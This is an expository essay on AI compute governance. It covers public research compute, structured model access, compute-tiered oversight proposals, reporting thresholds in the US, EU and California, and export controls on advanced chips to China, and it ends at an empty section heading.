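Britain chose to provide researchers with machines. In March 2023, the Future of Compute Review recommended that the government immediately buy about 3,000 advanced AI chips. That month, the government promised around £900 million for a new supercomputer and an AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI, the largest machine in that resource, opened in Bristol in 2025 with more than 5,000 chips.

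### Access to models that already exist

GovAI had meanwhile suggested a way for academics to study the most advanced models without training any. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane expected companies to stop letting outsiders download large pretrained models, because a company that gives away copies cannot easily charge for the model or prevent misuse. Most people would instead use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send requests to a model on somebody else's computer. An academic with plenty of compute but no API access could then not study the models that mattered most.

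They proposed that the NAIRR run its own platform with an API to many models, some hosted on the NAIRR's computers and others by their developers. Researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budgets on either kind. They could compare the answers of several models, fine-tune a model (train it further), and study its inner workings. The platform would monitor for suspicious use, such as generating large amounts of political text, and researchers would have to apply for access to the models that were easiest to misuse. Toby Shevlane had named this general approach structured access, meaning that people use a model through a controlled interface without getting a copy.

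GovAI's main argument for the platform was cost. In 2021 a group of researchers had published a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. Anderljung and colleagues guessed that the group had sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received answers of the same length. OpenAI charged $0.06 per thousand tokens, so the study would have cost:

10,000 × (20 + 20) tokens × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $24

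By comparison, the training run for PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung 2022), which presented the proposal to the American government in June 2022, gave the range as $9 million to $23 million. The cost of one such training run would pay for between 375,000 and 960,000 studies of the GPT-3 kind.

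The blog version also applied the calculation to students, rounding the cost of the study up to $100 to be safe. About 4,700 people a year completed AI doctorates at American universities, which implied roughly 19,000 doctoral students at any time. The government could give each of them $500 of API use, enough for five such studies, for about $9.5 million. That was about the cost of training Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind language model.

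The comparison shows that testing a model can cost far less than making one, but the two are not alternative ways to do the same research. The $24 covers the API charge but not the researchers' time or the earlier cost of training GPT-3. Studying a model's answers also cannot show how its training data or methods produced the bias. To find that out, researchers may need to train several versions of a model and compare them, which means paying for the compute to train them.

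Structured access also left academics dependent on the developer's permission. Anderljung and colleagues thought getting companies to take part would probably be the hardest step. Companies might take part to win public trust or to have outsiders find faults, and the NAIRR could pay them or offer good security for their models. Academics who trained models with NAIRR compute could share them on the platform from the start, and the government might require access to its own high-stakes systems. But GovAI proposed no way to compel private companies, so a company with an embarrassing model could decline to take part.

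Brundage and colleagues had preferred local copies for some tests because remote testing could miss problems. GovAI replied that a better API could close much of the gap. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3 remotely, and an API could in principle let researchers analyse a model's inner workings without handing over its weights, the adjustable values that make up the model. The developer would still decide how much to show. If the model stayed on the developer's machines, the developer might also see which faults the researchers were looking for.

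### What the United States built

The proposal was part of GovAI's response to the task force's interim report of May 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NSF had published *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* to collect comments on how to carry out the report. Heim and Anderljung wrote that the task force had planned three levels of software for different kinds of user, and they thought the API would fit into the highest. They approved of the report's protections for sensitive data but thought it included too little about the risks of the models that researchers would build, and they suggested more review for larger allocations of compute.

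The task force published its final report in January 2023. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* gives the price as $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That would have been a large sum for academic computing, but the six-year total was about 3 per cent of what the five companies in the blueprint spent on research and development in 2018.

NSF started a pilot in January 2024 that combined time on federal supercomputers with computing contributed by companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. This was quick to arrange, but it relied on company donations, which Brundage and colleagues had warned about, and involved the dependence that AI Now and Data & Society had predicted.

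In September 2026 NSF moved towards a more permanent arrangement by creating a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it and works with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR*. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, describes it as a joint operation of the universities that run the two centres. Both centres already operated public supercomputers, so the NAIRR has not become just a scheme for buying commercial cloud time.

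The budget is much smaller than the $2.6 billion the task force wanted. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) reports that NSF awarded UC San Diego nearly $60 million for two projects. The National Data Platform, which helps scientists find and share data, received $24.5 million, leaving about $35 million for the Operations Center. That $35 million is not directly comparable to the $2.6 billion because it pays for connecting researchers to compute, not the full cost of the machines they use.

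In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of regional hubs, which it describes as partnerships with state and local governments to give researchers, students and educators more compute. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that the programme will start with ten hubs. If NSF divided the money equally, each hub would get $10 million, about the low estimate for training PaLM in 2022. That could support many studies of existing models, but it would not be enough to train a model that could compete with those of the leading companies.

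Larger sums are going to AI in science generally. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, although total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Academics whose ordinary grants shrink may find it easier to get time on a supercomputer than to pay the people who would use it, so for them the question of compute or money is now a practical one.

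NSF and UC San Diego present the new centres as a way to speed up discovery, train people and widen access, the same aims that Etchemendy and Li set out in 2020. An academic may well use the machines to test a company's model, but the company still decides whether to provide a copy.

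## Scrutiny that rises with the amount of compute

A government that gives researchers free computing time can attach conditions to it. In 2022 GovAI proposed conditions that would become stricter as a project received more compute. Similar ideas already existed for private computing. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that companies renting out computers could do more to prevent misuse, and by 2021 Shahar Avin had sketched rules for a regulator to monitor the largest users. The later proposals would focus on a few very large projects and leave most other people alone.

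### Cloud companies as monitors

In 2020, cloud companies already used "Know Your Customer" checks, familiar from banking, to establish who their customers were, and acceptable use policies to forbid certain uses of rented machines. Brundage and colleagues thought the companies could extend both to cover the misuse of AI. They also suggested that the companies compare ways of detecting misuse, perhaps within an existing body such as the Cloud Security Alliance. They did not propose stricter checks for customers who used more compute.

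Anderljung raised that possibility a year later in his entry in Anderljung and Carlier's list of research ideas. He wrote that if cloud companies took more responsibility for what ran on their machines, they might develop ways to tell how much compute each customer could use, and perhaps cap it. He guessed it would be best to begin with small, clear cases and add to them as people learned more.

He also listed duties that did not depend on the amount of compute. Regulators could ask cloud companies to help enforce laws against deepfake pornography, which Virginia had banned, or against phishing and faked videos of politicians. A company would have to look at what its customers were making to do this. Measuring compute is less intrusive because a company can find a large project from its billing records, though it would still have to ask the customer what the project was for.

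Another proposal was to extend export controls to cloud computing. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with military uses. As the United States applied it in 2021, it covered certain advanced chips but not the use of those chips over the internet. Anderljung suggested that governments could interpret it to cover both. But he worried that treating compute mainly as a national security matter would make global cooperation harder later.

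### Cloud companies or chip makers

Anderljung asked whether a government should begin with cloud companies or with chip makers. A cloud company can see how much computing power its customers use, ask why, and cut them off the same day. Once a chip maker has sold its chips, it can do little except refuse the next order, unless the chips need a renewable licence to run.

But the developers with the most compute often own their machines, so Anderljung thought chip makers were more likely to supply the riskiest developers. A regulator would also have fewer chip makers to deal with.

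Heim and Anderljung noted in 2022 that some cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, are themselves leading AI developers. If cloud companies had to check their customers, Google would be supervising its own laboratories. Customer checks therefore seem better suited to developers who have to rent compute, such as a new company or a foreign group that cannot buy chips, than to the companies with the most compute, which someone else would have to check.

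### Avin's sliding scale

Avin proposed "sliding scale regulation", under which a regulator would impose more rules, controls and checks on an organisation as it gained access to more compute. Organisations with access to large amounts would have to report what they used it for. False reports could be illegal, and the regulator could make spot checks. Avin's paper was unpublished in 2021, so readers knew the proposal only from Anderljung's short description of it.

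Reports, penalties and inspections depend on one another. An organisation chooses what to report, a penalty gives it a reason to be truthful, and inspections create some chance that the penalty will apply. As an invented example, suppose a regulator inspects one report in twenty, and an inspection exposes a false report half the time. A company that files a false report then has a 2.5 per cent chance of being fined. If lying is worth $1 million to the company, the fine must exceed $40 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

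A regulator that concentrates on large users can inspect more of them. If Heim was right that there were fewer than a hundred in 2023, a regulator could visit each one every year. Recognising a false report during the visit is harder, because counting a company's chips does not show how they were used last month.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) published a version of this idea in *Future of Compute Review – Submission of Evidence*, which advised the British government to consider a "tiered" approach to monitoring and governing AI according to the compute involved. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two of her co-authors worked at the AI company Anthropic. The submission argued that AI projects using a lot of compute were more likely to have serious effects that were hard to anticipate. Tracking compute use would show a government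 where those projects were and give it a means to intervene.

Avin's later *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* relies less on compute. It sets out a flow chart for a developer who wants to train a large new model. The compute provider first checks the developer against a sanctions list. The developer then estimates the model's risk based on the abilities it expects the model to have. A high-risk model needs permission, through a licence or an approved form of peer review, and training a very high-risk model is a serious crime. With permission, the developer trains the smallest useful version, submits it to outside evaluators, and enlarges it in steps, with a new evaluation at each step. If the model behaves in unexpected and dangerous ways, the developer stops and tells the regulator.

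According to the blueprint, there was no agreed number of FLOP above which a model counted as dangerous, and FLOP is a crude measure. The blueprint describes work on the necessary industry of AI auditors as in progress, but says nobody had started on the laws against unlicensed training or the police capacity to detect it. The scheme excludes military and intelligence projects, so it would not cover the danger from governments with their own compute.

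### GovAI's tiers for public compute

A public research cloud can set conditions without a new law, because researchers apply to use it. On 30 June 2022 Heim and Anderljung advised the NAIRR task force to adopt "tiered access", under which larger allocations of compute would get more review. The NAIRR would have to ration its compute anyway, so they proposed that it consider how well applicants prepared for risks as well as scientific merit, and expect more care from larger projects.

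They chose compute as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. Leading systems as different as PaLM, GPT-3 and AlphaFold had all used a great deal of it. A more capable model has more uses, good and bad, so its impact is likely to be larger. Compute could therefore indicate a model's likely impact before anyone had trained it. The quality of the training data matters too, but researchers had no agreed way to measure it.

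Classifying projects by their intended use was an obvious alternative, but it could miss systems built for one purpose and then used for another. In 2022 scientists described making their drug-discovery system look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It found several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Heim and Anderljung did accept that health care and biometric identification might need stricter rules whatever the size of the model.

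The example shows that intended use is a poor guide to risk, but it also weakens the case for relying on compute. The dangerous system was a specialised chemistry tool, not a large general model like PaLM, and a tier based on size alone could have missed it. Heim and Anderljung partly allowed for this by suggesting different thresholds for different fields, since leading protein models needed much less compute than leading language models. They also recognised that a model's eventual effects depend on how people build it into larger systems, which cannot be predicted from its training compute.

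They described the requirements for the smallest and largest amounts of compute, but not for those in between. Researchers who received little compute would face few requirements or none. They might describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would spot-check whether they were using the compute as agreed.

Developers using the most compute might have to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing. They would also go through a longer review and agree in advance how they would publish and use the model. The NAIRR might require an outside audit or a red team exercise. It might instead give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found. The most capable models could reach the public through an API with filters and monitoring.

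Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds at a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run, a figure researchers often published. They did not specify the fraction and said that choosing one would be difficult.

On 5 August Heim and Anderljung made the same proposal to Britain's Future of Compute Review, in case it recommended a national compute fund. They also expected regulation in general to become more demanding for more capable systems over the coming decades, and thought that compute could help determine how demanding. A condition on a public grant would then be an early trial of a rule for private companies.

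### One project at three sizes

Suppose a university group in 2022 wanted to train a language model to answer questions about scientific papers. The proposals contained no numerical limits, so this example uses invented ones, set as fractions of PaLM's training compute, as GovAI suggested. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The middle tier begins at 0.1 per cent of that (2.5 × 10^21 FLOP) and the top tier at 10 per cent (2.5 × 10^23 FLOP). The running times are based on each chip performing 10^14 useful operations per second.

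| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion | 175 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 140 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Running time | 1 chip, 2 weeks | 64 chips, 11 days | 1,000 chips, 36 days |
| Cloud company | Ordinary terms of use | Identity check | Identity check, questions about purpose, possibly a cap |
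| Regulator on Avin's scale | Nothing | Perhaps a short report | Report on purpose, penalties for lying, spot checks |
| Public funder on GovAI's tiers | Project description, code of conduct, possible spot check | Perhaps a written risk assessment | NIST framework, long review, audit or red team, rules on release |

The proposals contain little about medium-sized projects, so the middle column is guesswork. For a small project, the group would notice hardly any difference between the schemes. For a large one, GovAI's tiers are the most demanding because they also cover how the group tests and releases the model.

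The schemes also measure different things. A cloud company sees only what a customer rents from it. If the group divided the large project among ten companies, it might stay below the limit at each one, and only someone who could add up its use across all ten would notice. Avin's scale applies to the compute an organisation can access, so a company with 100,000 chips would be at the top even while training the small model. GovAI's tiers depend on the allocation, which has to cover failed runs and experiments as well as the final run. A group that needed as much compute for experiments as for the final run would ask for twice the amount in the table.

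A limit defined as a fraction of the leading model's compute also rises as that compute grows. The large project uses about 12.5 per cent of PaLM's compute. If the compute of leading models doubles every six months, the project will fall below 10 per cent of the leader's compute, and so into the middle tier, in about two months. The group's model will not have changed, so reducing scrutiny of it makes sense only if the danger comes from models at the frontier.

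### What the two governments did with the advice

The American task force accepted the general concern about responsible use but not the link to the amount of compute. In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) recommended tiered access to data, controlled by the data providers. For resource allocation in general, it recommended review "grounded in principles of scientific integrity and ethics", but not closer review for larger allocations. According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), the organisation running the NAIRR was to draw on NIST's framework, which GovAI had wanted for the top tier. FedScoop reports that the task force also wanted users to sign agreements and officials to monitor ethical questions as the research went on.

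Giving every project the same ethics review may have been reasonable for the NAIRR. Few academics would receive enough compute to approach the frontier, so a top tier of review might have applied to almost no projects. But a uniform review gives officials no reason to spend more time on the few large projects.

A panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google's vice-president of research, wrote the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The panel treated the shortage of compute as the problem to solve. It made ten recommendations, mainly about investment, coordination, skills and security, and its summary of them includes no scrutiny tied to the amount of compute used.

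Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung and OpenAI's Girish Sastry had advised the review from different organisations, and then replied to it together in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They welcomed the investment but called the result "a missed opportunity". They pointed out that the review acknowledged the "novel risks" of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and recommended nothing to address them.

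Whittlestone and colleagues combined the earlier proposals in their reply. Researchers who used more of the planned public compute would have to show that they used it responsibly or accept outside review. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. Cloud companies would vet the few customers who used very large amounts of compute, including by checking whether their work might contribute to human rights abuses. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested that the government begin with a voluntary reporting pilot, since some companies seemed willing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that governments should "have insight about training runs above a certain scale".

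Support from OpenAI and Anthropic staff shows that some large developers could tolerate such rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would constrain them, because a company with lawyers and safety staff can meet a reporting requirement more easily than a new competitor. The high threshold was meant to exempt small companies.

In 2023, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, choosing to study the risks of advanced AI without regulating its development. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, from July 2025, describes a plan to direct compute "toward our highest priorities and most transformative opportunities". This is a way to choose which projects deserve public compute, but it doesn't determine how much review each one needs.

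### Privacy, backlash and the Parler case

In 2021 Anderljung listed several risks of governments making compute providers responsible for their customers. More monitoring might invade customers' privacy. Providers might resent the new duties and resist later ones. Heavy regulation might slow AI development in the country that imposed it, and customers might leave for providers that scrutinized them less.

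A high threshold answers part of the privacy objection well, because the great majority of customers would never come near it. For the few who did, what the duty required would matter more. Amazon could report that a customer had used 5,000 chips for two months without reading any of the customer's data, but Amazon or the government would need to know much more to find out whether the customer was training a dangerous model. Cloud companies would also have a commercial reason to object, since customers such as Netflix rely on their discretion.

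Whittlestone and colleagues argued that a government that watched the few high-risk projects closely could let everyone else move faster. This is plausible if the alternative is a rule for all of AI. Compared with no rule, the checks would add work for the largest projects, and a licence requirement could delay them while officials decided whether to approve them.

Anderljung used Parler, a social network, as a recent example of a customer moving elsewhere. Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, after people had used it to organise the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon cited breaches of its terms of service, and other companies also dropped Parler. The site was offline for about a month before it found a new host, SkySilk. Anderljung thought Parler could have returned much sooner with more money and expertise, for instance by running its own servers. He expected customers switching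 providers to be a large problem, and saw this as a reason for countries to coordinate their rules. Strict companies might also create a market for lax ones, which would be harder to govern.

The case shows how quickly a cloud company can act, since Amazon needed no new law to remove a customer. An AI developer would probably find it harder to move than the case suggests. A social network runs on ordinary servers, which thousands of companies rent out, but far fewer can supply the accelerators for a large training run. A rich developer could build its own data centre, as Anderljung imagined Parler doing, but would then need chips from a small number of makers. The risk that developers will move elsewhere is therefore more serious with medium-sized projects, which many cloud companies around the world could host.

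### The American order and the customer-check rule

Reporting duties tied to compute became American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models used mainly biological sequence data. Companies also had to share their safety test results and explain how they protected the models from theft. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no known model had yet passed 10^26 operations.

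The order also resembled Avin's scale in that anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its size and location, whatever they used it for. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days, so the government would learn that an owner could train a reportable model before the owner had trained one.

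President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending reporting duties that had lasted less than fifteen months. He could do this alone because the duties rested on a president's order and not on a new law.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order against malicious hacking that Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and Biden's order had added the reports on AI training. The department had not issued a final rule by the time Biden left office. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports but left the 2021 order in place, and the proposal seems to have stalled since then. Customer checks by cloud companies,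 the part of the idea that Brundage and colleagues had described first, have thus had less success in American law than reporting by developers.

### Thresholds in European and state law

The European Union put its threshold into law with the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. According to *Compute Thresholds*, an unsigned online guide, the number was chosen to cover models of about GPT-4's scale. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the European Commission to fine developers for breaches from August 2026.

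Europe has also come closest to a scale with several steps. In guidance from July 2025, the Commission suggested 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of such models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10^25, a model is presumed risky enough for the stricter duties. Its developer can argue that it is not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users.

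American states took longer to adopt compute thresholds. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and required owners of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough compute to reach it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes Newsom asking whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning a model's cost and compute. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law that kept the same threshold but dropped the customer checks.

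The Californian law took effect in January 2026. A developer counts as a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training to adapt the model. It must publish information about each new model above that threshold and report serious safety incidents to the state. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the requirements depend on what a company can afford as well as how much compute it uses. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in 2027. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so their future is uncertain.

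### Whether a number can do this job

Companies have disputed the reasoning behind all of these thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells language models to businesses and had an interest in lighter rules, but later evidence supports part of its case. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, even some of the most capable of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold at which California requires a published report on each new model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

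Defenders of compute thresholds usually make more modest claims for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study, says compute corresponds to performance "with occasional surprising leaps", and considers thresholds useful for deciding which models a law covers. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Heim co-wrote, recommends that regulators use thresholds as a first filter, update them, and add other measures. Models above a threshold would get closer examination, and the results would determine what their developers had to do. This is more cautious than the 2022 proposal to the NAIRR, whose top tier could have tied audits and limits on release directly to the amount of compute.

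Filtering models by compute lets developers know before training begins which rules will apply. Without a threshold, a government would have to examine every model to find the risky ones or rely on developers to come forward. This is why Transformer calls thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. But if a threshold misses some of the most capable models, regulators need another way to catch them, such as the Commission's power to add models to its list.

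Compute totals also have to be checked. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, divides this into two tasks, verifying the totals that developers declare and finding undeclared training runs. Even the first is difficult when a total is near a regulatory threshold. A developer that declares 9 × 10^24 operations avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk. An outsider's estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 would not prove the declaration false, because the usual estimation methods can differ by a factor of two.

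## Controlling the chip supply chain

A government can require companies under its own laws to report their training runs. It has little power over a developer in another country, but it can try to keep chips from that developer. Anderljung wrote in his part of the 2021 list he compiled with Carlier that researchers had studied this side of compute governance in by far the most detail. Most of that work came from CSET and concerned China.

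In Anderljung's summary, CSET argued that China could not make the most advanced chips and had to import them. The United States and its allies should keep it that way, CSET argued, and then use their position to monitor where advanced chips went or to restrict some of their uses.

### From design to finished chip

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes the whole process of producing a chip. The process can involve more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings before the chip reaches a customer.

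Engineers first decide what the chip has to do, design its circuit and turn the circuit into a physical layout. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, so designers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made pieces of design, known as core IP. Some companies, such as Nvidia, only design chips and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to manufacture them.

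The factory, or fab, starts with a thin disc of silicon. One machine lays down a film, and another covers the film with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves the coating in the shape of the circuit. Etching tools carve that shape into the film underneath. The fab cleans and flattens the surface before it begins the next of what may be dozens of layers. A packaging plant then cuts the disc into separate chips, tests them and seals each one in a case.

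Khan and colleagues estimated how much each step adds to the industry's total value and where the firms have their headquarters, mostly from 2019 data:

| Step | Share of value | Largest market shares | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Design software (EDA) | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
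| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

A step in chip production can give its suppliers a lot of power even if it adds little value. Electronic design automation (EDA) software accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the supply chain's value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without it, and American companies make nearly all of it. CSET called such steps "chokepoints" because China needs them to make advanced chips and only the United States and its allies can supply them.

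The fabrication figures understate the concentration because they mix old chips with new ones. The industry names each generation of chips by a size in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors in the same area. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that could make, or planned to make, chips at 180 nm or below. The count fell to 26 at 45 nm and to three at 5 nm: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A factory for the newest chips cost more than $10 billion to build, and equipment could account for 80 per cent of that. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below, and only ASML sold machines for the very newest chips.

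### Blocking the machines and selling the chips

CSET treated restrictions on selling chipmaking machines and restrictions on selling chips as separate policies, and wanted to be much stricter about the machines. A country that cannot buy the machines cannot make advanced chips but can still import and use them, while one that cannot buy the chips has to make its own or do without.

Khan and Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines for chips at 45 nm or below. The three countries already required licences but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world fab capacity would eventually fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent with advanced chips weighted more heavily. They assumed that China's imported machines would wear out and that China could not replace them.

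They also wanted to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial purposes. If Chinese companies could not buy foreign chips, they would buy from Chinese fabs instead and help fund the industry that the machine controls were meant to hold back.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, examined this in more detail and compared several possible cutoffs. The second column below shows how much more it would cost to use the best chips China could still make than to use 5 nm chips. The third shows how much projected Chinese equipment spending suppliers stood to lose in 2021.

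| Controls start at | Cost relative to 5 nm chips | Sales at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | under 2 times | none |

Khan thought 28 or 16 nm would be the most sustainable threshold for controls. China already had many 45 nm machines, and a threshold of 5 nm would hardly hold it back. Khan also wanted countries to act together and control only goods that China could not make, because broad controls by the United States alone would send customers to foreign suppliers.

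Khan would refuse chip sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that worked with the military, and allow most others. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the industry. Losing those sales could severely damage American chip companies.

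Khan proposed a separate plan for AI chips. Sellers would first report who had bought them and how many. Governments would restrict sales only to buyers they found developing AI unsafely, unethically, or for military use. Cloud companies would vet very large customers, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips it could not buy. The plan depended on distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones, and American officials came to doubt that this was possible.

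### Interdependence, Taiwan and a longer lead

Khan wanted to keep China dependent so that democracies would have leverage over how it used chips. Anderljung emphasised other benefits. Governments would find it easier to agree on rules if there were fewer companies and countries in the supply chain, and countries that depended on one another would have more to lose from a conflict. He called a third benefit, a longer American lead in AI, more controversial. It is a benefit only if a race is safer when the leader is far ahead, or if the American government is likely to use AI better than the Chinese government.

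The second and third benefits conflict. American companies depended on sales to China, which by Khan's figures supplied 24 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and 29 per cent of that of Applied Materials, a maker of fab equipment. A government that cuts off chips to extend its lead also gives up much of this interdependence. Anderljung therefore wanted the United States to use its position sparingly, at least at first, and expected most of the value to come from interdependence and from tracking chips. He pointed out that the United States had shown such restraint during the Cold War, when it let some supercomputers go to the Soviet Union.

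China had tried and failed to build an advanced chip industry, but Anderljung thought strict controls would give it a stronger reason to try again. If it succeeded, the world might end up with two separate chip industries, and outsiders would know less about Chinese AI. Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop machines as good as ASML's best, and suggested that the United States offer to relax its controls if China ended its subsidies.

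The worry that export controls would push China toward self-sufficiency in chips assumes that China was not already trying as hard as it could. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the decisive change to April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. Chinese leaders then began to treat chips mainly as a matter of national security and to expect harsher measures. Later controls may have strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they did not start it.

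*Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, also published by CSIS, makes the more general objection that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China, which would eventually make chips anyway, as Japan and South Korea had. This argument is stronger for ordinary chips, which many countries can make, than for chipmaking machines that only one company sells.

Taiwan was another risk, because TSMC's most advanced factories are there. According to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022), TSMC made 92 per cent of the most advanced chips that American companies designed, and Chinese companies also relied on it heavily. Anderljung thought a Chinese invasion might fail to capture the factories intact, because the fighting or Taiwanese saboteurs could destroy them. He also thought other countries might refuse to sell China the materials to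 run any factories it captured. Export controls could make an invasion more likely, because China would have less to lose from a war if it could no longer buy its best chips from TSMC.

Anderljung's concern that a national security framing would hinder global cooperation also applied to chip exports. Some people replied that the United States would restrict trade with China in any case, so restricting chips as well would make little difference to relations. He doubted this because he expected China to react more strongly to restrictions on products it considered more important.

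Writing in October 2021, Heim focused more on predicting government policy than on evaluating it. In a footnote to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he called it "reasonable and somewhat likely" that governments would impose harsher export restrictions on AI hardware, and might legally classify the hardware as a weapon within decades. His prediction about export restrictions came true within a year.

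### The controls of 7 October 2022

The first sign of new American export controls came on 1 September 2022, with the news that the government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes weeks of confusion before the full policy appeared on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, set out the policy in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

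Exporters now needed a licence to send certain chips to anyone in China, and the bureau would normally refuse it. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

speed (trillion operations per second) × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

data exchanged with other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by quoting the speed in a different number format. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. It just met both conditions, since 312 × 16 = 4,992. The data-rate condition was meant to single out chips for large clusters, which need fast links.

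A separate rule covered only parts that the exporter knew were going to a Chinese supercomputer that could perform at least 10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet.

The controls on manufacturing were at least as broad. They covered fabs making processors at 16 or 14 nm or below with modern transistor designs, and fabs making advanced memory chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau would refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs by default and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help these fabs, even when the equipment was foreign.

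The controls reached beyond American goods through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced fab used American equipment, so TSMC could not make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer without an American licence. The United States had used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and Khan had noted that TSMC complied.

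### How closely the rule followed the proposals

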